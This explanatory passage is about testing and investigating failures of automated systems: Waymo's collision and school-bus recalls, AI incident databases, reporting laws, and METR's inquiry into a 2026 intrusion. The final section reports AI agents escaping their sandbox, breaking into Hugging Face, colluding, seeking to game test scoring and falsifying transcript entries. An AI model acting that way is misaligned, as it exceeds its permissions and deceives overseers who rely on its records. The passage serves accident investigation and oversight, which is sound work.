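In studies published in 2021 and 2022, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that happened around Chandler between 2008 and 2017, then simulated them with Waymo's software in place of the human drivers. According to Chen and Shladover's summary, the software avoided or reduced the severity of every crash except those in which another vehicle struck the simulated Waymo vehicle from behind. It avoided all 20 crashes that involved a pedestrian or cyclist.

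The choice of crashes favours the software. In each one, at least one human driver, cyclist or pedestrian got into a fatal situation, and replacing a speeding or drunk driver with software that obeys the speed limit will often remove the conflict. The set contains no crashes that only software would cause. These simulations also used synthetic sensor data, whereas Waymo's later library relied mainly on recordings.

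The 2022 study ran NIEON through conflicts that someone else had started. Kusano and colleagues report that it prevented 84 percent of the serious injury risk, and they cite this as evidence that the benchmark is demanding. The result also means that much of the benefit in these crashes comes from being sober and watching the road, so comparing the software with the drivers who actually crashed would be a poor test of its quality.

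### Santa Monica: a faster reaction or a slower approach

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. It also says that, based on the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

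Both impact speeds are Waymo's own figures. The NTSB confirmed in its preliminary account that the car had been travelling at 17 mph, but gave no speed at impact. If the car and the modelled human both started at 17 mph and braked at 7 metres per second squared, the difference between 6 and 14 mph comes from the car braking only about 0.3 seconds sooner. A human who responded a tenth of a second earlier than the model would have hit her at about 12 mph, and one who responded a tenth of a second later would have hit her at about 16 mph. Waymo's statement does not give the response time it used. Publishing the impact speed for a range of response times would be more informative.

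Even if 14 mph is right, it covers only the response after the girl came into view, because the model starts timing at the surprising event. By then the car was already doing 17 mph beside a line of vehicles outside a school. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the agency's investigation, concerns whether the car showed appropriate caution given the school, the time of day and the children nearby, and that includes how it was driving before the girl appeared.

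| The comparison starts when | The human and the software share | It tests |
|---|---|---|
| The girl comes into view | Speed, position and everything before | How quickly and how hard each one brakes |
| The car turns into the street | The school, the queue and the time of day | What speed each one chooses |
| The car drops off its passenger at the school | The destination | Whether each one would take this street at all |

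The approach speed matters because braking distance is proportional to the square of the speed, so a small change in speed has a large effect. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes a distance proportional to 17² − 6² = 253, while stopping from 15 mph takes one proportional to 15² = 225. If the car had approached at 15 mph, with the same reaction and the same steady braking, it would have stopped before it reached her. A careful human approaching at 12 mph would also have stopped in time, and so done better than the Waymo car, even with the slower reactions that Waymo's model implies, assuming at least half a second before braking.

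This calculation assumes the girl appears at the same distance from the car whatever its speed. A slower car would have been further back at that moment, and she might have finished crossing before it arrived. She came from the car's left, and the impact was near its right headlight, so she had nearly cleared its path. A tester should vary her starting time and running speed as well as the car's speed, and count runs without a conflict separately.

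The NTSB placed the collision in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph one. If the car drove straight at 17 mph from the end of the 15 mph zone until it braked, it left that zone about two seconds before the impact. The NTSB has not said how fast the car was going inside the 15 mph zone, and NHTSA said it expected to examine whether the car adhered to speed limits.

The two agencies also describe the street differently, which affects the test. NHTSA wrote that the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB, drawing on video, reported that she got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at a stop sign and ran between it and the SUV in front. A queue at drop-off time is a stronger reason to slow down than one parked SUV, because children are getting out of the cars and might appear from several places instead of one. Waymo's library already included pedestrians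 emerging from behind double-parked vehicles in 2022.

The same limit applies to events in which nothing surprising happens until it is too late. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) reports that in 2025 a Waymo car in San Francisco pulled away and killed a cat underneath it. The cat had been there for several seconds while a woman tried to coax it out, crouching beside the car. Critics said a human driver would have noticed something was wrong, but a model of how fast people brake cannot be used to test that claim.

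### A newer model, and who should run it

In June 2026 Waymo announced ReD ("reference driver"), a new model it developed with Delft University of Technology. Waymo (2026) says NIEON models when a person might react, while ReD can also model how a competent driver anticipates risk and avoids getting into a conflict. *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) reports that the 14 mph figure for Santa Monica came from the previous model.

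ReD simulates a driver who keeps predicting what other road users will do, usually on the assumption that they will follow the rules. When events depart from the prediction, the model accumulates "surprise". Once the total reaches a threshold, the driver drops the current plan and chooses a new one, such as braking or swerving. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, tested the model against human data in three situations: the car ahead brakes suddenly, an oncoming car cuts across, and a car turns into the driver's path without giving way. They adjusted the settings by hand to fit the first two situations and kept them for the third, which is a fair check that the model was not merely fitted to its examples.

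All three situations involve another vehicle, and in each the model's performance can be judged only after a conflict has begun. None includes a pedestrian, a school or a queue of parked cars. The published tests therefore support ReD as a model of how drivers respond to other vehicles, but they do not establish what speed it would produce on a street like the one in Santa Monica. Testing that would require data on the speeds at which careful drivers pass schools at drop-off time. The average speed of traffic would be unsuitable, because the average driver may not be careful.

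Legal proposals have the same difficulty. Koopman, whom Chen and Shladover cite, has suggested judging an automated car by whether it imitates how a reasonable human driver reduces risk, for example by slowing down near a school. Chen and Shladover say it is unclear how anyone would evaluate this in practice.

Waymo built the car's software, the simulator and NIEON, and four of the seven people who developed ReD work there. That does not make the results wrong, and Waymo has published far more about its method than most companies. But applying NIEON to some scenarios takes expert judgement, as Kusano and colleagues acknowledge, and peer review of the model does not cover how Waymo applied it to a particular collision. Crash rates from outside researchers can't be used to verify this either, because they measure how often the cars crash, not what a human would have done in a particular case.

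An independent test of the Santa Monica claim would need the car's log. An outside group would set the reference driver's response time, braking and starting point before seeing the result, then report a range of impact speeds. Academics can use ReD's research code for this kind of benchmarking under its licence, but not commercially. NHTSA and the NTSB are better placed than an outside group to get the log. As late as November 2026, The Straits Times mentioned NHTSA's investigation without reporting an outcome.

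A developer can already write two tests from the collision. In the first, the car is doing 17 mph when a child appears between two stopped vehicles, and the tester looks for the shortest distance at which the car can still stop. The second starts before the car enters the 15 mph zone, with a queue outside the school and children getting out. In half of the runs, no child enters the road. The car passes if, at each gap in the queue, it is going slowly enough to stop for a child who appears at a distance the developer fixed in advance. If that distance is 5 metres, the highest passing speed is about 12 mph, assuming the same delay and braking as for the cut-out.

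## Checking in service that a fix has worked: Waymo and school buses

Software that passes every test can still fail on the road, so the developer has to keep monitoring its vehicles after an update. Waymo's robotaxis kept illegally passing stopped school buses after the company had installed a fix across its fleet. The public records of this case show much of what a developer needs to check a fix in service.

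### From the Atlanta video to the recall query

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a stop sign on the side of the bus. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street on the bus's right. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to pupils who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) says a local television station showed video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus that month.

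NHTSA opened its inquiry on 17 October. It had one report, of an incident without a crash, but it thought similar incidents had very likely happened before, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

Waymo's engineers were by then looking into a rise in such events. They traced it to a software release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. Waymo's cars have features that keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including public and school buses. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off. Waymo gives this explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), an NHTSA form that the manufacturer fills in.

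On 30 October Waymo decided to send out a fix ahead of its next regular release. It installed the fix between 5 and 17 November, after what it called successful validation. By the time it filed the recall on 10 December, every affected car had the new software.

Meanwhile, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. In one, the car drove on while a pupil who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating during the times pupils get on and off buses. Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it would agree, but the company refused the district's request.

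Five of the 19 cases came after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to The Robot Report. Some of those cars may not have received the update yet, since the rollout took 12 days, but that can't explain events after 17 November. Wilkins (2025), in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses Isn't Working*, reported at least one such event by early December. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four by the time the NTSB began its own investigation in January 2026.

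On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its inquiry with a recall query, RQ26006, to examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the filing, reports that NHTSA dates most of the incidents it had identified to after 17 November 2025. Waymo said in January that none of the events had involved a collision. In November, according to The Straits Times, it told reporters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

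The published counts differ because they cover different dates, places and kinds of event. The Atlanta figure in the table comes from The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

| Date of the count | Incidents | Vehicles | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1, in Atlanta | About 2,000 | NHTSA, opening its inquiry |
| November 2025 | 19 in Austin | – | School district's letter |
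| December 2025 | 6 in Atlanta since May | – | School district, in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
| December 2025 | 12 citations that Waymo linked to the defect, from 25 September to 14 November | 3,067 | Waymo's recall report |
| December 2025 | 20 in Austin | – | Wilkins |
| January 2026 | At least 24 in Austin | – | CBS News |
| November 2026 | 8 citations from Austin; total confidential | 2,895 | NHTSA's recall query, in Bot Mutiny |

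The Atlanta count starts in May, three months before the release that Waymo blamed. If any of the six cases happened before that release, something else caused them, and even a perfect fix for the recalled defect would not have removed that cause.

### What happened on 12 January 2026

One of the Austin violations after the fix had a different mechanism from the mechanism described in the recall. At about 7:55 a.m. a school bus stopped to pick up pupils on East Oltorf Street, which has two through lanes in each direction and no central divider. The bus's red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car was coming the other way.

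According to the NTSB, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service in which a person elsewhere gives a driverless car information or advice. Another car went past before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and a car behind it followed.

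The software behaved correctly until it acted on the remote worker's wrong answer. It would probably have passed a test on its own, because a simulation usually has no remote worker. The simulated car would stop and send its question, then either wait for a reply or receive the correct one from the test program. The software would also have passed the test for the recalled defect if the car no longer moved off to get out of the bus's way.

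The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, and its preliminary account does not describe what the agent could see. Several explanations are possible, and each suggests a different test:

- The question combines two others, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on. An agent who was unsure about the signals had no obvious way to confirm the bus.
- Strobing lights are dark for part of each cycle, so a still image or a poor video link could make them look switched off.
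- Four cars had driven past the bus before the agent replied, which could have suggested that traffic was free to go.
- If most questions of this kind concern buses with their signals off, agents may get used to answering "No".

### Testing the car and the remote worker together

Tests should include remote assistance whenever a remote worker's answer can change what the car does. NHTSA already treated it as part of the system in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which it sent to Waymo nearly six weeks before the Oltorf Street incident. NHTSA asked what role remote assistance played around stopped buses, what criteria allowed the car or the remote worker to decide to proceed, and how Waymo designs changes to the remote workers' interface.

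A tester can add the human part in stages.

| Test | Who answers the car's question | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | Nobody | The car moves off by itself |
| Software with scripted answers | The test program answers correctly, wrongly, late or not at all | The car obeys a wrong answer although its own sensors detect a stop arm |
| Software with remote workers | Trained staff, using their normal screens and network connection | How often people answer wrongly, and in which conditions |

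The scripted version takes few enough resources to run on every release. Its most important run repeats the Oltorf Street scene with the answer "No". If the car detects an extended stop arm, it should stay where it is despite that answer, and perhaps ask a second person, because wrongly proceeding could kill a child, while waiting needlessly would delay the people behind it.

In the version with people, the tester mixes recorded or staged bus scenes into the workers' ordinary requests without telling them, because workers who know they are taking a school-bus test will look for stop arms. Some scenes need to show buses with their signals off, since otherwise a worker could get full marks by always answering "Yes". The tester records the answer, the response time, the image on the worker's screen and the car's next movement. Showing the same scenes to two groups of workers, one with a single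 combined question and the other with two separate questions, would show whether the wording causes mistakes.

This test needs a large sample, because a trial of 100 questions could easily miss an error rate of 1 percent. Waymo told CBS News that its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. If the cars asked for help in a tenth of 2,000 weekly encounters, a 1 percent error rate would produce two wrong answers a week, which is too many unless the car can reject a wrong answer.

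### Writing the failing test before the fix

The developer should write the test while the faulty software is still available. To test for the recalled defect, the tester runs the August release in a simulated car that has stopped for a bus, and continues each run until the stop arm folds away. Once the car has moved off too early in at least some runs, the tester runs the fixed version on the same scenes.

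Waymo's description of the defect, the events in Atlanta and Austin, and NHTSA's questions supply most of the variations.

| What varies | Values to try | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bus signals | Warning lights, red lights, stop arm opening, fully out or closing | NHTSA's definition includes buses that are preparing to load and those that are finishing |
| Direction of approach | From behind, head-on, from a side street | Atlanta involved a side street and Oltorf Street an oncoming car |
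| Road | One or two lanes each way, with and without a central divider | State laws differ on when oncoming traffic must stop |
| Other traffic | None, cars passing the bus, a public bus waiting behind | Waymo's software moved off to avoid holding up priority vehicles |
| Children | None in view, waiting, crossing, just across | The law does not depend on whether the car can detect a child |
| Length of the stop | 10 seconds to 3 minutes | The car failed after it had stopped, so a short run could end too soon |

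The test set also needs runs in which the car should drive on, such as past a parked bus with its signals off or after the stop arm has closed. Without these, a developer could pass every test by making the car wait beside any bus indefinitely.

All of this should become regression tests. The feature that kept cars from obstructing priority vehicles had been in Waymo's software for some time, but the violations that Waymo attributed to it began only when engineers changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. A team working on prediction has little reason to think of school buses, so the tests have to run on every release.

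### Deciding in advance what would show that the fix had failed

Before installing a fix, the developer should write down what result on the road would count against it. Otherwise, the developer can easily explain away each new event as a leftover from the old version or as a separate problem. The simplest rule is that any illegal pass by a car with the new software reopens the investigation. Under that rule, the violation reported by early December 2025 would have reopened the investigation a few days before Waymo filed the recall. To apply the rule, the developer needs to know the exact software version in each car at the time, which NHTSA asked Waymo to supply for every incident.

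A rule of this kind also needs a minimum period of observation. Austin's 19 violations in roughly three months of school amount to about 1.5 a week. If violations are independent and happen at a steady rate *r* per week, the chance of none in *t* weeks is

*e*^(−*rt*)

If the fix had changed nothing, the chance of two weeks without a violation would be *e*⁻³, or about 5 percent, so two clean weeks would be fairly good evidence that the fix had some effect. If violations continued at a tenth of the original rate, there would be only 0.15 a week, and it would take 20 clean weeks to rule that out with the same confidence.

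Waymo's statement that it has received no citations since March 2026 covers about that many school weeks, allowing for the summer holiday. If accurate, it is real evidence of improvement. However, citations are a narrower measure than incidents, and their number would also fall if Waymo's cars met fewer buses. The statement also doesn't isolate the effect of the November fix, since later changes to the software or to remote assistance may have caused the improvement.

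The finding that most incidents came after the fix also needs care, because the weekly rate could still have fallen. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before 17 November and 25 in the next 18 school weeks. The rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 1.4 a week, so the fix would have helped without solving the problem. A rate per encounter with a stopped school bus would be better than a weekly rate, because the fleet may have grown or moved to new districts. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters for each car, but that figure is not public.

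Waymo also says its cars do better around school buses than human drivers, and it mentioned that Austin had recorded more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers before the district reduced the number. Over a 36-week school year, 10,000 violations would be about 280 a week, compared with Waymo's 1.5 a week in autumn 2025. At those rates, Waymo's cars did better than human drivers only if they made up more than about 0.5 percent of the vehicles that met stopped buses. Checking this would require Waymo to publish how often its cars met stopped buses, and someone to estimate the same figure for human drivers. Even a favourable result would not excuse a known fault that the company could correct.

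### Counting from a source the company does not control

None of these events involved a collision, so a developer who searched only crash records in autumn 2025 would have found no sign that the cars were passing stopped buses. The inquiry into the Santa Monica collision, by contrast, began with a report from Waymo.

Austin's evidence came largely from cameras on the buses. The bus on Oltorf Street had several, including stop-arm cameras that photograph vehicles passing while the arms are out. Bus cameras are well suited to checking a fix because the school district controls them and they record human-driven and automated cars alike. They miss violations near buses without cameras, and a district has to review the footage.

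Waymo's own monitoring can fill some of those gaps. It found an event on 22 September 2025, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on, although nobody had issued a citation. Comparing the two sources also gives an estimate of what both have missed. If the company's logs contain 20 violations, the cameras record 15 and 12 appear in both, the estimated total is

20 × 15 ÷ 12 = 25

The two lists together contain 23 different events, so about two are missing from both. This estimate assumes that an event's presence in one list does not affect its chance of being in the other. If both sources mainly record the obvious violations, the true total is higher.

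For other kinds of failure, the outside source might be a city's traffic cameras, emergency-call records or complaints to a transport authority. The developer should arrange access before installing the fix, so that the same source covers the periods before and after the change.

### Flooded roads and construction zones

Waymo filed two more recalls in 2026 for faults that appeared in service. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. Waymo then recalled 3,791 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo wrote that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a lane that could be impassable.

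The fault described there lies in how the car responds to the water, so a car with the fault would pass a test that checked only whether its software detected the water. The tester should vary the car's speed, the depth and length of the flood, the distance at which the car detects it and the traffic behind. The car passes if it stops before the water or takes a safe route around it.

As an interim measure, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps, and NHTSA (2026) said all affected cars had these changes by 20 April. The changes narrow the ODD but do not fix the fault, and a burst water main could still flood a road on a dry day. The changes need their own test, in which the weather worsens during a trip and the car has to leave the affected area. The driving test should run with the restrictions switched off, since they would otherwise keep the simulated car away from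 the water and hide the fault.

The other recall, in June, covered 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA said the software might let a car enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and keep driving at speed. Waymo had already restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes. It planned to make the cars avoid construction zones and recognise when they were inside one. These two abilities need separate tests. One test starts before the closure, with cones or signs missing in some versions. The other starts with the car already past the barrier, where it has to slow down and find a safe way out among workers and machinery.

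NHTSA's acknowledgement of the construction-zone recall describes the remedy as still under development. According to a later version of Waymo's report, also published by NHTSA (2026), Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and started returning cars to freeways on 25 June. Anyone dating a fix from recall papers should therefore check for amended versions. The return to freeways is the natural starting point for counting failures, because nobody can observe whether the new software works on freeways while the cars are kept off them.

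### Monitoring rules and shared scenarios

NHTSA does not approve automated vehicles before they go on the road. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet its standards, and the agency investigates afterwards. A draft United Nations regulation for ADS would require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles continuously on the road and report safety-related events to the authorities. A working party of the UN forum that writes international vehicle regulations approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the full forum for a vote planned for that June.

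The usefulness of such a rule depends on which events must be reported. A rule confined to collisions would have missed every school-bus violation described here. The definition in NHTSA's request to Waymo is a better model because it covers passing a bus that is preparing to load, loading or finishing loading, or that has its stop arm out at any time, whether or not anyone is near the car.

Other developers could also use the tests developed from such a case. Safety Pool, a scenario library set up by the University of Warwick and the company Deepen AI, lets organisations share scenarios and search them by operating conditions. A company preparing to launch in Texas could search it for school-bus scenarios before its cars encounter a school bus on the road.

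The entry would have to cover what happens after the car stops for the school bus, as well as the approach. Waymo's cars often did stop, and the failures came later, when the software determined that the car was in the way or a remote worker gave the wrong answer. A useful shared scenario would specify how long the bus stays, which vehicles wait behind the car and what reply the car receives if it asks for help. It should also include the pass criterion and a note of which software failed the scenario, if the contributing company allows that. Companies may be reluctant to publish their failures, but a library's staff could write the first version from recall reports, which are already public.

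## Investigating and recording failures of other AI systems

Language models and software agents also fail in use. Software agents are programs, usually built on a language model, that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account. No standing public body investigates these failures individually, as the NTSB does with crashes. Developers usually investigate their own products, journalists report the failures they hear about, and editors collect the news reports in databases.

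NHTSA's work has partial counterparts for other AI systems. The European Union and California require developers to report some serious incidents, and New York will from January 2027. None of these laws requires authorities to publish individual reports, so a tester looking for failures still depends mainly on news coverage.

### What the public databases contain

Anyone can submit an event to the AI Incident Database, and its instructions are to submit when in doubt. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to gather news articles. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies records from the AI Incident Database. The AIAAIC Repository covers "incidents and controversies" involving AI, algorithms and automation. The count in the table is from *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases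 in critical digital infrastructure* (2025).

| Collection | Source of records | Size | Typical contents | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | News reports sent in by the public or found by editors | Incident numbers up to 1618 at the end of July 2026 | Description, date, organisations allegedly involved, links to reports | Events that harmed or nearly harmed someone |
| OECD monitor | News articles gathered by software | About 17,600 incidents and hazards in September 2026 | Summary, date, country, type of harm, links to articles | Also events that could plausibly lead to harm |
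| MIT tracker | AI Incident Database | Depends on that database | Adds cause, type of risk and level of risk | Same as its source |
| AIAAIC | Mainly news and trade media | 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024 | Description, technology, sector, type of concern | Also job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing |

The OECD's total is about 11 times that of the AI Incident Database, largely because of how the OECD collects entries and what it counts. One OECD entry for September 2026 is a Chinese minister's warning about AI and national security, which contains no failure that a tester could reproduce. The MIT tracker can't independently confirm entries in the AI Incident Database, because a mistake in the database will also appear in the tracker.

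The number of records in a database can rise because of its editors' own work. The AI Incident Database added 109 incidents between February and April 2026 and 148 between May and July, an increase of 36 percent. But in *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) explains that he had been searching news from south-eastern Europe for events the database had missed. He writes that the next batch included a cluster of reports from Kosovo and some incidents involving autonomous vehicles. He also told TIME that journalists cover only some incidents and that people do not submit all of those to the database.

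These collections have especially poor coverage of failures that happen before release. In one version of the MIT tracker, only 2 percent of incidents came from before deployment, and the most common purpose of the systems involved was making deepfake videos. A company testing an unreleased agent is therefore unlikely to find many comparable failures there.

### What a news report leaves out

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an event in which an agent with remote access to a user's computer changed the system and left the machine unusable. To reproduce it, a tester would need the user's instruction, the model version, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the agent's permissions, the state of the computer and the commands in order. A news story would usually give only the outcome and perhaps the product's name.

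The version matters because developers change models often. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, which then flattered users excessively. OpenAI thought the cause might be a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. A tester asking a different version the same questions might find nothing wrong. The system prompt can matter just as much. In May 2025 a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The same model with its earlier prompt probably would not have done this.

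Ezell and colleagues say that existing databases do not systematically record the information needed to find causes. They want investigators to have logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools it used. Much of this is private. A log can contain a customer's files or the model's chain of thought (the text it produces while working through a task), and companies have little reason to give either to a voluntary database.

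*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and two systems for classifying them, and similarly concluded that some uncertainty about causes, severity and technical details is unavoidable. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) also found that the repositories lack robust ways to collect technical information. It describes the AI Vulnerability Database, which aims to catalogue weaknesses in models and the evaluations that reveal them. This database is closer to what a tester needs, but Ezell and colleagues include it among the collections that do not systematically record causes.

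These judgements cover the databases as a whole. To measure the gap for a particular purpose, a tester can draw 50 relevant records at random and count how many include the model version, input, settings and tools. If none include all four, the true share among relevant records is probably below 6 percent, by the same calculation as for unseen crash types.

The databases are still useful for functional scenarios. A headline about an agent deleting a customer's files is enough to start writing a test, but the test writer will have to assume most of the concrete values.

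### What the law makes developers report

The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, such as those companies use to select job applicants. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a status the Act presumes for any model whose training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover "frontier" models, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

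| Law | Applies from | Deadline | Required contents | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Not listed in the article, which leaves the detail to guidance | No duty to publish reports |
| EU, Article 55 | 2 August 2025 | "Without undue delay" | Relevant information about the incident and possible corrective measures | No duty to publish reports |
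| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use | Reports exempt from public-records law; anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Much the same as California | Annual report by a new state office |

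The dates for Article 73 are later than in the original Act. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Guides that give August 2026 are out of date.

Both EU duties use the same definition of a serious incident. It must lead directly or indirectly to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. "Indirectly" could cover a case where a person acted on a system's wrong answer, much as the Waymo car on Oltorf Street acted on a remote worker's wrong answer.

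California's definition is narrower. It covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.
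- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Most failures that a tester would want to know about are not on this list. An agent's deletion of a company's database would qualify only if one of the four conditions applied. By comparison, NHTSA's Standing General Order requires a report when a robotaxi hits a post and does more than $1,000 of damage.

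The reports also contain little detail. A developer can satisfy California's law with three facts and a short statement, without supplying a log or a model version. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice accompanying the EU's rules for general-purpose models agree to provide more. They agree to report the chain of events, the model involved and an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that contributed, and to send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Commenting on an earlier draft, Ezell and colleagues noted that the EU had not explained how to carry out a root-cause analysis or what information to base it on.

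A developer can lose evidence by updating a model or letting its logs expire, much as investigators lost the truck's engine data at Williston. Two provisions of the AI Act address this problem. Under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities before altering a high-risk system in a way that could affect a later study of an incident's causes. Providers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

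### The inquiry into the July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine how the agents behaved. METR's resulting *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the closest thing yet to an independent accident report on AI agents.

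It is unclear whether the reporting laws would have covered the event. Nobody reported a death or injury, so in California it would probably count only as deception of the developer, if it counted at all. Article 55 applies to models on the EU market, but OpenAI never released the internal model behind most of the intrusion. Neither law's reporting duty would have required OpenAI to invite outside investigators.

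METR and OpenAI agreed the terms on 29 July, nine days after OpenAI had traced the intrusion to its own agents. On the same day, OpenAI (2026) announced that the assessment would inform its own technical report. The terms included seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question and also set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July.

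Two METR employees and one from Redwood did the work. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but their first drafts said the records were incomplete, so they went back twice, for a total of six days. They began with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought, and finished with about 1,300.

The team's check for missing records is worth copying. The team drew 100 messages at random from those the agents had exchanged, then looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. On the second visit, 15 of the messages concerned the intrusion, and the team could find the writers of only three. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held about 30 percent of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much larger set of transcripts. In the final check, the team found the exact action behind 93 of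 100 messages and probably identified the agent behind another six.

The team spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and could request data, but it had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. It also could not run the internal model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. That protects the model as evidence, but the investigators could not change one condition and see whether the behaviour recurred.

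METR reached these main conclusions:

- About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had communicated with each other, and about 700 of them took part in the intrusion.
- Agents often recognised that it was outside their task, but this seldom stopped them.
- Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test would be scored, so that they could pass it without solving it properly.
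- Many agents had been given tasks that were impossible to complete, which pushed them to look for ways to cheat.

These findings are less certain than the number of transcripts suggests. The text was far too long for three people to read, so the team had AI agents do most of the analysis. These agents made errors that the team missed for some time. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the intrusion, and METR could not rule out that the model had misrepresented some of the evidence. At least 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that the agents under investigation had falsified, a problem that a car's crash recorder does not present. The examples METR found were small and obvious.

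OpenAI published its own findings on the same day, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. OpenAI gives more weight to another motive, calling agents' attempts to look up answers online a primary driver of the incident. METR used software to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The software classified about 60 percent as mainly seeking information about the scoring and about 30 percent as mainly seeking answers or other agents' records, but METR did not have time to check the classification carefully. Having both accounts helps a developer because the two motives call for different tests.

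### How the inquiry compares with an NTSB investigation

| | NTSB | METR's inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The NTSB | OpenAI, by invitation |
| Who sets the scope | The NTSB | METR and OpenAI by agreement; OpenAI chose the dates |
| Access to records | Can compel with a subpoena | Whatever OpenAI agreed to supply |
| Control of the text | The Board | METR, but OpenAI could remove any non-public information |
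| Evidence open to the public | A docket of factual reports and records | Extracts and paraphrases in the report |
| Follow-up | Public recommendations, with a published status for each | OpenAI's planned fixes were out of scope |

METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis. Its need for future invitations was a greater constraint. METR wrote that its work depends on good relations with companies, and that concern about discouraging them from inviting outsiders had affected its decisions on drafting, editing and redactions, though it stood by its conclusions. The NTSB also relies on companies for technical help, but it can open its next investigation even if the last company disliked its report.

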